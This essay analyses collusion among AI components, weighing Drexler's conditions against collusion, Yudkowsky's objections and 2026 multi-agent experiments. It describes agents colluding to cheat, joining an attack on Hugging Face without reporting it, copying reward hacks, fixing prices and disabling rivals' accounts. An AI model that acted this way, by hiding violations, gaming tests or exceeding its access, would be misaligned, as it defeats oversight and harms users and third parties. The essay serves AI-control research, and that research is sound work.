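Every critic that reviews the hospital's plan might notice the outside conversion service and still say nothing. This would be collusion, in which components cooperate towards an end that their users would reject. Critics that all miss the same fault need better information or different training, but neither helps if they have found the fault and are covering for the planner.

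Designers can't solve this by building components that refuse to cooperate, because a critic that reports a planner to the managers is cooperating with the managers. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) argues that wanted and unwanted cooperation are so alike in structure that it is hard to teach one ability without the other. Developers already teach agents to coordinate efficiently by training them to share out large programming jobs. One reader of the essay suggested defining collusion as a secret agreement. That fits many cases, but most people wouldn't say that friends planning a surprise party had colluded, and agents could also do harm together without trying to hide it.

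### Drexler's twelve conditions

Section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence* contains Drexler's answer, and he republished it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Its title says that collusion among superintelligent oracles "can readily be avoided". (An oracle is a system that only answers questions, though Drexler counts plans as answers.) He treats every component as an actor that might deceive people for its own ends, and asks what would make conspiring a losing strategy. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite ones that hinder it, and argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the second set:

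| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Why engineers would choose the second anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few components | Many components | Several competing proposers give better answers |
| Sensitivity to defectors | The scheme works even if some stay out | The scheme fails unless everybody joins | Several critics catch more bad answers, and any one of them can expose a scheme |
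| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
| Communication | Any component can reach any other | A few limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can hardly observe | Fixed models that start afresh give stable results |
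| Shared knowledge | Everybody knows that the conditions above hold | Components don't know one another's circumstances | Developers train each component on what its own task needs |

If Drexler is right, people could get trustworthy answers from a group of models without trusting any of them. Partial success at alignment would also be more useful, because a few honest components could expose the dishonest ones.

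However, the conditions depend on one another. Having many components helps prevent collusion only if a scheme needs nearly all of them. Suppose each component has a 10% chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others. In a system of three components where the scheme needs all three, the chance that all are willing is 0.1%. In a system of 20 where any three are enough, the chance that at least three are willing is 32%. The managers should therefore add components that can expose a scheme, such as critics who see the whole plan, and be more careful about adding ones that could only join it.

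Many products do not meet Drexler's conditions. They often use copies of one model, which might have no reason to expose one another. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer has to count copies as a single source of information. He thinks limits can still work on copies, since they cannot agree on anything new without a channel between them or synchronize their actions without a shared clock. Critics of his list have also pointed out that language models learn from much the same text, and that components working over the internet are hard to keep apart. He replied that each of these problems weakens one of the six obstacles in some systems. That is fair, but a team of copies with open internet access has all these problems at once.

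### The value of one honest report

Suppose that the hospital's system has 20 components, that collusion ends as soon as one of them tells the managers, and that each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, or 12%

If they all decide alike, either all of them report or none does, and the chance of silence is 90%. Between these extremes, components might decide in groups:

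| How the 20 components decide | Separate decisions | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 90% |
| In four groups of five copies | 4 | 66% |
| In ten pairs | 10 | 35% |
| Each for itself | 20 | 12% |

Much of the dispute between Drexler and his critics is about which row applies. Managers who don't know which one does should not be much reassured by the last row. If they think the components are equally likely to all decide alike or to each decide independently, the chance of silence is 51%, and adding components can never bring it below 45%.

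Raising the chance that each component reports helps whether or not the components decide independently. If each has a 50% chance of reporting, twenty independent components would all stay silent about once in a million times, while twenty that always make the same decision would stay silent half the time. So it is worth giving components an easy way to report and rewarding them for using it.

### Twelve hundred agents and no report

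In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found one another and worked together on ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), none of the 1,200 alerted OpenAI, though the technology newsletter Platformer mentions three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

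If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that none of them would report would have been about 6 in a million. For that chance to reach even 5%, each agent's chance of reporting would have to be at most about 0.25%. So either these agents were far less likely to report than the 10% assumed above, or they did not decide independently, and either would make it less safe to rely on an honest report.

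But this was not a test of Drexler's design. Most of the agents were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. They exchanged messages freely for days, and the attack did not need all of them. They were all taking the test, and nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others. Of Drexler's six obstacles, only the large number of agents was clearly present, and it did not prevent the collusion. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that very simple measures would have stopped these agents, and that they colluded because they were so inclined to work together.

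That inclination is a difficulty for Drexler's argument, which concerns what would make collusion a losing strategy for a self-interested component. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They were often keen to help even when it didn't advance their own task, and did not leave the work to others. A penalty on a component's own score may not deter it from colluding if it is willing to sacrifice that score for its peers.

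However, the agents did not all behave identically. *The Hugging Face cascade* (2026) compares the attack with a simulation in which each agent joins once it sees enough others taking part. Among the 533 agents that had been present for at least four hours beforehand, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in ten hours. In the simulation, the same rise took about 20 minutes when agents had identical thresholds and 13 hours when their thresholds varied widely. The essay therefore rejects a suggestion it quotes, that so many copies are "like one guy".

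This is weak evidence of independence. The essay has only two measured points on the real curve and converts the simulation's rounds into minutes by a rough rule. Agents that differ in how soon they join a scheme may still be similar in whether they would report it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, perhaps because they did not know about it or had used up their budgets, and none of them reported anything either.

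### How two agents could steal cookies

Incentives can also fail with agents that care only about their own scores. Christiano explained why in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), then gave his reasons for not yet being convinced that collusion was a serious obstacle. In his example, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent intervenes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. On any single day, an agent gains by intervening, so it seems that neither would steal.

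If the agents can make binding promises, however, each can promise to intervene only if the other does, and both will then steal without being stopped. If they cannot make promises, repeating the game can have the same effect. An agent that steals a cookie and stops the other's theft earns 2 points that day, but if the other then blocks all its later thefts, it earns nothing more. Two agents that leave each other alone earn 1 point a day each, so by the third day each has more than the agent that intervened.

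The designer could let the components interact only once, but they might still coordinate by talking or by observing each other's reasoning. If the designer prevents that too, each may know enough about how the other thinks to predict that it will cooperate. Christiano compares such a system to one that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to get it. It is safe only if the designer has thought of every way it could get the cookie. On this view, a careful designer should assume that components with different goals will end up pursuing some compromise between those goals.

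Christiano doubts this view because of how developers train models. In the standard method, a model answers a case, and the training program shifts it slightly towards whatever would have scored better on that case. Under simplifying assumptions, the model provably does nearly as well over many cases as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. A model that lets thefts pass scores worse than one that stops them, so training moves it towards stopping them. This is true even if stopping a theft leads to worse cases later, because the method never compares the cases a model gets with those it might have had. This kind of training therefore doesn't teach a model to give up points now in return for a partner's help later.

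This is a good argument about a critic trained on one review at a time. It is less reassuring about agents trained on long shared tasks, where a reward at the end can reinforce every step that led to it, including favours to a partner. If the hospital has a choice, it should use critics that were rewarded in training for each fault they found, rather than for the whole team's success.

### Yudkowsky's objection

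Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Soares led, objected when Drexler posted section 20 on an online forum in 2022. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to imagine that people could get 20 systems, all much smarter than their builders, to betray one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that nobody had thought of, but they may not need one. Each can simulate how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. In principle, they can do this without exchanging messages or meeting repeatedly, so limiting communication and memory would not prevent it.

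Systems with different goals could still collude. Suppose one wants to cover the Earth with factories and the other with solar panels. If people stay in charge, they may switch both systems off. Each system would rather help get rid of people and then toss a coin for the planet, since a half chance of getting what it wants is better than none. Only systems with exactly opposite goals, or some equally unusual combination of goals, would have nothing to gain from a bargain. Giving one system the job of attacking the other's plans is not enough to give them such goals, and Yudkowsky thinks current training methods come nowhere near the control that would require.

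People would be left out of the bargain because each system cooperates only with partners whose reasoning it can model and who can model its own. The systems can model one another, but people cannot model them well enough to predict what they will do. If people could, Yudkowsky argues, they would not need an elaborate arrangement of 20 systems, because they could negotiate with a single one or build one that they knew would cooperate with them.

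Yudkowsky also objects to the jobs themselves, because systems that spy on one another have to think about minds, conflict and deception. He would prefer a single system that works on a narrow engineering problem and never thinks about minds, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to, although he does not expect that to go well either. His objection identifies a real drawback of Drexler's approach, since a critic that can recognise deception also has much of the knowledge needed to deceive.

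Other participants in the discussion thought that Yudkowsky had divided the AI systems from people too simply. If some of the 20 systems are partly aligned, they may prefer to ally with people rather than with the other systems. People would also stop using a model they had caught in a deception, so each conspirator has reason to confess before another does. The systems Yudkowsky describes would take this into account and cooperate only if they predicted that enough of the others would keep quiet. Whether they collude then depends on how accurate those predictions are and on whether any of the 20 has different goals from the rest.

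### What Drexler says the objection assumes

Drexler replied that this argument did not apply to his proposal. Yudkowsky's 20 entities have lasting goals, which give them a common interest in getting rid of people. Drexler's systems perform bounded tasks at a superintelligent level and need not have any goals beyond those tasks.

He also considers the worst case, in which components do develop world-changing goals and infer that others like them exist. If they can infer that much, he argues, they should also infer that the system contains components unlike themselves, including judges and competitors whose job is to expose them. They would then correctly conclude that collusion is risky or impossible. Predicting what others will do therefore helps conspirators only if the others really would conspire. For example, if one of 20 components is an honest critic, the other 19 cannot prevent its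 report even if they predict it.

Drexler argues more generally that the burden of proof lies with his opponents. He claims only that some designs prevent collusion, so they would have to show that all designs fail, not just describe one that does. He wrote that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", and he cited Christiano's earlier complaint that nobody had stated the assumptions behind the case for inevitable collusion. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he thinks the hard question is which systems people can produce with current training methods while there is still time.

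Drexler is right that the objection does not rule out his whole approach, and this matters because researchers had been dismissing it on those grounds. But the hospital's managers have to choose one particular system. Even if they know that some design resists collusion, they don't know whether theirs does, and they can't wait for a theorem. They need an estimate of how likely collusion is in the system they are about to use.

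### Large groups and pairs

davidad takes a position between the two. He finds it convincing that designers could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks that this takes careful design and a large group of systems. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as AI debate, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

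Prover-estimator debate meets two of the conditions that Drexler says help collusion, because it has only two AI players and, according to Irving, they need to be similar. The two players could settle on a false answer that the human judge would easily accept, with no third system to challenge it. An open agency that used this kind of debate would need other critics, from different developers, to review what the debaters had agreed on.

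davidad does not say how large a group has to be. In the reporting calculation, getting the chance of silence below 1% takes 44 independent components if each reports 10% of the time, but only seven if each reports half the time. Far fewer than 44 companies build highly capable models, so most of the 44 would have to share a model with others and might decide alike. Seven components that were built separately and often report would be easier to find, and probably more useful, than a crowd of reluctant copies.

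davidad also relies on giving AI systems jobs in which collusion would achieve little, such as suggesting where to split a calculation in his proof-searching design. He considers this a poor means for such models to coordinate with one another or to seek power.

### What each side would have to show

Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems with different training having goals that outlast their tasks, and predicting one another well enough to cooperate even when designers have cut off communication. The cooperation among the 1,200 agents does not show this, because they were mostly copies of one model and relied on constant messages. Even then, they sometimes failed to coordinate, for example by overwriting one another's work. Better evidence would be two separately built models that cannot communicate and that both keep quiet about each other's violations, although each would gain by reporting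 them.

Drexler would have to show that in a real system the components do report, and that their decisions are close to independent. The managers could measure both by staging 100 small schemes and giving each component the chance to join or report. With 20 components that each report 10% of the time, about 12 of the schemes would go unreported if the components decided independently, and about 90 if they all decided alike. Far fewer than 100 schemes would be enough to make the difference obvious. But a component that can tell a staged scheme from a real one may report only the staged ones. The result would also apply only to the models tested, and Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable ones.

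At present, Drexler's claim seems plausible for separately built systems that answer single questions, have no shared memory and include critics with a duty to report. It is much less plausible for large teams of copies that work together for days and message one another freely, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build such teams. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* recommends studying the ability to collude separately from the inclination to do so. Its author plans to propose deliberately building models that are very good at coordinating with one another, so that researchers can test which safeguards still work against them.

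## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

A team of AI agents can do harm without colluding, even if each agent behaves well on its own. Developers usually test models one at a time, so they can miss this kind of harm. For example, three of a hospital's agents could each give a stranger one harmless fact about an unnamed patient, and the three facts together could identify the patient.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a formal model to show that agents that are corrigible alone, meaning that they accept correction, can resist it as a group once each takes the others' choices into account. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many safety properties of individual agents fail to carry over to groups. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of when this happens in ordinary work.

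### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents that share a goal, using the same 12 tasks for both. The main comparison used only Claude Opus 4.1. For ten tasks, the team was an imaginary consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and one agent wrote the final proposal. The researchers took these ten tasks from cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. For the other two, the team was a software team. In every task, the business goal conflicted with other people's interests.

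One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. Its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of minorities, who refinanced repeatedly and paid late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, selling them loans with automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend this to regulators. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and gave the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

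On average across the tasks, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" means agreement with the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, as judged by AI models. An agent that refuses a job gets a high ethics score for doing nothing, but excluding refusals shrinks the gap by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also gave single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 against 0.38 for teams. Only one person rated each proposal, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

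The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but the gap on one of the software tasks did not shrink. GPT-4.1 scored low both alone and in a team, so it had no clear gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model behaves well alone but not in a team.

Opus 4.5 might suggest that better models will remove the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models and found no such trend. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28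 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal to some extent. In a second task, they built a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. The table gives the single agent's lead over the team in percentage points, for sepsis cases caught and for misinformation kept out of the top 50 articles:

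| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five. Its teams built programs that missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, but on the news task its teams did almost as well as the single agent. A developer who had tested only the single agent, or the team on only one task, could not have predicted this.

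The budget was also one of the teams' goals, so their choices were not simply disobedient. The study treats the single agent's compromise as the right one, which seems fair when a missed case is fatal, but this is a judgement. The results show that the same model makes a different compromise in a team than it does alone.

### When checking the whole is nobody's job

No agent in these teams had instructions to do harm, and they all shared a goal. Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that dividing the task had caused much of the trouble. When a manager split up the work, any constraint it left out of an agent's instructions tended to get lost. Agents that made financial projections or searched the web rarely thought about ethics. Some agents did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them.

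In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others are present who might deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for this tendency in AI agents. They had an AI model read each transcript of the sepsis task and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than a single agent. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

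A team can do worse than one agent even though it has more chances to notice a problem. Suppose a single agent has a 90% chance of testing the whole program, but each agent in a team of nine has only a 10% chance, because it regards the job as someone else's. If they decide independently, the chance that anybody tests it is

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

Each agent would need a chance of about 23% for the team to match the single agent. If the nine agents are copies that always make the same decision, the team's chance is only 10%.

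Across the five models, the single agent's average lead on the sepsis task was 24 points. It fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the lead. On the news task they account for 16%, a share that could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them, so another factor may have caused both the behaviours and the scores. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis result, but something else must explain most of the gap on the news task.

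Something similar happens when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with one agent that served everybody. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for releasing software. In the computing setting, researchers' agents had to share an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

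In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the single agent 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams failed to book in time, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end, so the failures were usually not due to missing information. The teams failed to be useful rather than showing bad intentions, but missing an urgent appointment harms a patient whatever the cause.

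### What helped

In Srinivasan and colleagues' standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. Giving all nine a group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat on the sepsis task, but it was not a reliable remedy. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

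Two measures together worked much better. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the finished system, and appointed one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file. With both measures, the teams came close to or outperformed the single agent on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task. Appointing a safety lead without the document gave less consistent results. The document did not make agents test more, so it probably helped by making them more cautious. In a further test with Opus 4.1 on the consultancy tasks, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's.

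This is encouraging, but a safety lead that can change any file conflicts with the principle of least privilege. If the lead were misaligned, it could rewrite the whole program. The hospital might prefer a lead that can test everything and stop the transfer but cannot edit anything. The evidence for this design is mixed. Paliskara and colleagues found that even a lead that could only give advice improved Claude teams' use of the computing budget. But the reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' study could demand changes and still did not close the gap. Perhaps this was because each reviewer looked at one part of the program, whereas the lead was responsible for the whole. Nobody has separated the effect of the lead's wider view from that of its wider powers.

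A small change to the scaffolding can prevent some failures. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments with group orders, one user might ask for only a side dish, and another user's agent would place the order before reading the message. When the researchers reran cases in which the team had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46% of the time with no changes, and letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. The figure rose to 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, which enforced the check without relying on the agents to do it unprompted.

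### How cheating spreads

The teams described so far went wrong mostly through omission. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that break an explicit rule. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code designed to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna.

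When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work, and an automatic check marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The mark was part of the reason, because the rate fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents can also learn a working method from a cheat, which may be why so many copied it even after the reversal.

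Vaid built networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Honest agents could slow this down if they warned the team before the system accepted the cheat. A warning in the team's chat held cheating to 20% when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. When the record did mark it as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

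Fresh starts also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. This is useful evidence for episodic tasks, although the experiment tested only one kind of note and one kind of temptation.

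Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no program could pass without cheating. Agents may have less reason to cheat in real work. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so choosing a particular developer's models is not a reliable way to prevent cheating.

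One of these experiments is encouraging for decomposition. Vaid had another copy of gpt-5.6-luna review submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the workers that then saw those cheats in the record, 34% still cheated. The model therefore enforced the rule almost perfectly as a reviewer, even though it often broke the rule as a worker. If the reviewer had also judged the workers' submissions and done equally well, it would have accepted fewer than one in a hundred of their cheats. This reviewer could see the whole program and had a definite rule to apply, unlike the reviewers of separate parts in the sepsis task.

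### What kind of teams these were

The open agency in Drexler's proposal has separate roles, and his conditions against collusion add different components, opposed jobs and few channels between them. The teams in these experiments had only some of these features:

| Study | Separate roles | Different models | Opposed objectives | Restricted communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly: agents emailed only their contacts |
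| Srinivasan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, but all agents shared the files |
| Vaid | Only where there was a reviewer | No | No | Partly: in the networks, agents saw six neighbours |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Mostly no: same job for different users | No | Partly: users' requests competed | Only in the teams without messages |

None of the experiments mixed different models within a team of working agents. This matters because copies of a model tend to do the same thing at the same moment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game together, 18 of which created a code branch with the same name. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a traffic experiment in which a forecast about other drivers led agents built on one model to make similar choices. Of 240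 human participants, 129 averaged journeys of less than an hour, but no agent did. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch.

It is less clear that cutting communication would have helped. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, Opus 5 teams scored higher without messages (81%) than with them (70%), because they still shared the patients' notes and perhaps wasted less effort. In the computing task, however, their score fell from 30% with messages to 7% without them.

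### Decomposition itself, or these teams

Most of the results count against teams of copies that share a goal and a workspace, with nobody responsible for the whole. This still matters because such teams are easy to build. But several of the measures that helped were forms of decomposition: a separate reviewer, a separate safety lead, and a rule that the scaffolding enforced. The experiments also left out a central part of Drexler's design, since no person compared plans or approved one before the agents acted. We therefore don't know whether a manager at the bank would have rejected the team's lending plan or welcomed it.

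One finding does count against decomposition itself. The programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had separate roles and could not message one another, as a cautious designer might want, and their narrow jobs seem to have been part of the problem. Any design that limits what components know runs the same risk unless it also gives some component or person a view of the whole and the duty to act on it.

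Giving these teams competing interests and restricting their communication would not be enough by itself to prevent collusion. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. However, several of Drexler's other conditions were missing, because the agents were copies of one model in a repeated game and each could see what the others did.

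Opposed goals can also cause harm when agents share too much access. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote software that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Agents built on Mythos 5, one of the models tested, ended 98% of their runs in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In an open agency, a critic opposes a planner by writing objections and should have no access to the planner's account or files.

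None of these experiments directly tests whether structure can contain a misaligned component. Shen and colleagues came closest when they told some of the consultancy's agents to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents made the final proposal less ethical. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with various chains of command, and the arrangement made little difference. This is only limited evidence against the idea that structure protects people, because the arrangements varied mainly in who could email whom and what each agent specialised in. None gave an honest agent the power to block a proposal or contact a human client directly.

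A direct line may matter even when every agent is honest. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. An agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. If the hospital gives one critic the pharmacy's old records and another the nurses' notes, the managers should read each critic's objections before the critics see one another's, instead of receiving a single verdict after the critics discuss the plan.

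## The case for starting with today's models

No experiment has yet tested an open agency with all its parts, although the models and software for one are easy to get. Drexler has argued since 2023 that people can start with the language models they have. His case rests on five premises:

1. Suitable components exist. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models readily take on many different roles.
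2. The design specifies roles, so stronger models can fill them later. Drexler says that the pattern scales. He doesn't spell out the further step, that work done with weak models will therefore keep its value, so that step is a reconstruction.
3. The structure tolerates components that only usually behave, so nobody has to wait for a breakthrough in alignment. Drexler argued this in 2023 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.
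4. Human organisations supply patterns that people have already tried. This is also Drexler's, from the same essay and from *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.
5. Researchers can already observe how structures fail. This is a reconstruction too, based on the experiments of 2026 and on Drexler's older view that small failures usually come before large ones.

### How well the premises hold

Today's models meet Drexler's own standard for suitable components. In a 2023 footnote, he wrote that by "language models" he meant something like GPT-5 or GPT-6, and OpenAI has since released both. But current models are better at some roles than at others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models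 to design new tests and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Scoring an argument is close to a critic's job, so today's critics are probably weaker than today's acting agents. A hospital should therefore be careful about relying on them. Their weakness matters less for research, because researchers can use mediocre critics to study how a structure copes with them.

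Stronger models can fill the same roles but may not need the same structure. AI researchers often cite a "bitter lesson", that simple systems have repeatedly outperformed complicated ones. If it applied here, scaffolding built in 2026 might soon be useless. Drexler answers that the lesson is about how models learn, not how people use them afterwards, which is the purpose of scaffolding. Even a model that can do every job needs different instructions for each. He adds that stronger models make elaborate structures easier to build, since one model can help design the roles and then fill all of them.

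Structure that only makes up for a model's weaknesses will become outdated sooner. In Gowda's scene editor, the code that kept the smallest model from failing made the best model worse at choosing operations.

Drexler claims that components only need to behave well most of the time. He starts with two chatbot failures from early 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot had slipped into an erratic persona called Sydney, and users had found a prompt, known as DAN, that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. He attributes these failures to chatbots having to answer any user on any topic. A component that converts prescriptions gets one kind of input and can take few actions, so developers only have to make it behave well in that role. Drexler also wants the system to depend little on any single proposal, evaluation or action, so that it can survive an occasional serious mistake.

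But a model that "usually behaves" could be one that makes random mistakes in 1% of cases, or one that behaves perfectly until it has a good enough opportunity to misbehave. Caps on each action limit the harm from both, while voting helps only with the random mistakes. So Drexler is right that research can start without a breakthrough, and so can work like the hospital's, where managers can keep the old records and cap each payment. But his premise doesn't show that people could safely let such a system make irreversible decisions. He still calls further progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful.

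Human organisations are a sensible starting point for comparison. Drexler observes that institutions get people to do their jobs through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without controlling what they privately want. He thinks AI systems can be more stable and easier to steer than people in every role, so the same structures should work at least as well. The team experiments partly support this, since appointing a safety lead, a common remedy in human organisations, helped there too.

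However, organisations rely on facts about people that don't hold for AI models. A bookkeeper and an auditor are different people, and either can go to prison for fraud, whereas the hospital's critic may be a copy of the planner, and the hospital cannot threaten it with prison. Human organisations also fail quite often. Shen and colleagues took their consultancy tasks from cases against real companies, most of which presumably had managers, reviewers and lawyers.

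The last premise is the easiest to confirm. Researchers have already seen teams of agents lose track of constraints when a manager divides the work, copy one another's cheating, and fail to report that cheating. These failures are easy to reproduce, but they are limited to what today's models do.

### Five areas of research

In 2023 Drexler listed five areas of work that fit this approach. His descriptions are general, so the suggestions in the right-hand column are only examples of what a small team could do:

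| Drexler's area | What a team could do now |
|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment: getting models to do roughly what people intend, most of the time | Train a critic for one role, rewarding it for each planted fault it finds, and compare it with a general model that has only a prompt |
| Interpretability of the whole system: what components read, write and send one another, and kinds of memory that people can audit | Have another model reword every message before delivery. If the system then performs much worse, the original wording may have carried information that readers couldn't see |
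| Guidelines for practitioners: which designs have manageable problems and which are dangerous | Run one task under a dozen arrangements of roles and permissions, and publish the failures too |
| Malign behaviour that AI systems could carry out or assist, and ways to counter it | Tell a planner to hide a harmful step in a migration plan, and record which critics find it |
| Human alignment: incentives for people to use AI cooperatively and to stop catastrophic uses together | Build a way for one company to show another that its safeguards are running, without revealing its data |

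Drexler warns that the work on malign behaviour requires careful handling of dangerous information. One reader of his list compared it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and thought people should not try it. That worry is reasonable for weapons plans but much weaker for a hospital plan with a hidden data leak, because an attacker would learn little from it.

Human alignment is the least technical area, but engineers can contribute. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for sharing some facts while protecting others, including automatic redaction, query filters, time-limited access, and permissions that several parties must grant together. Better tools of this kind would already be useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,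 saying it could speed up other developers.

### Goals and plans in plain language

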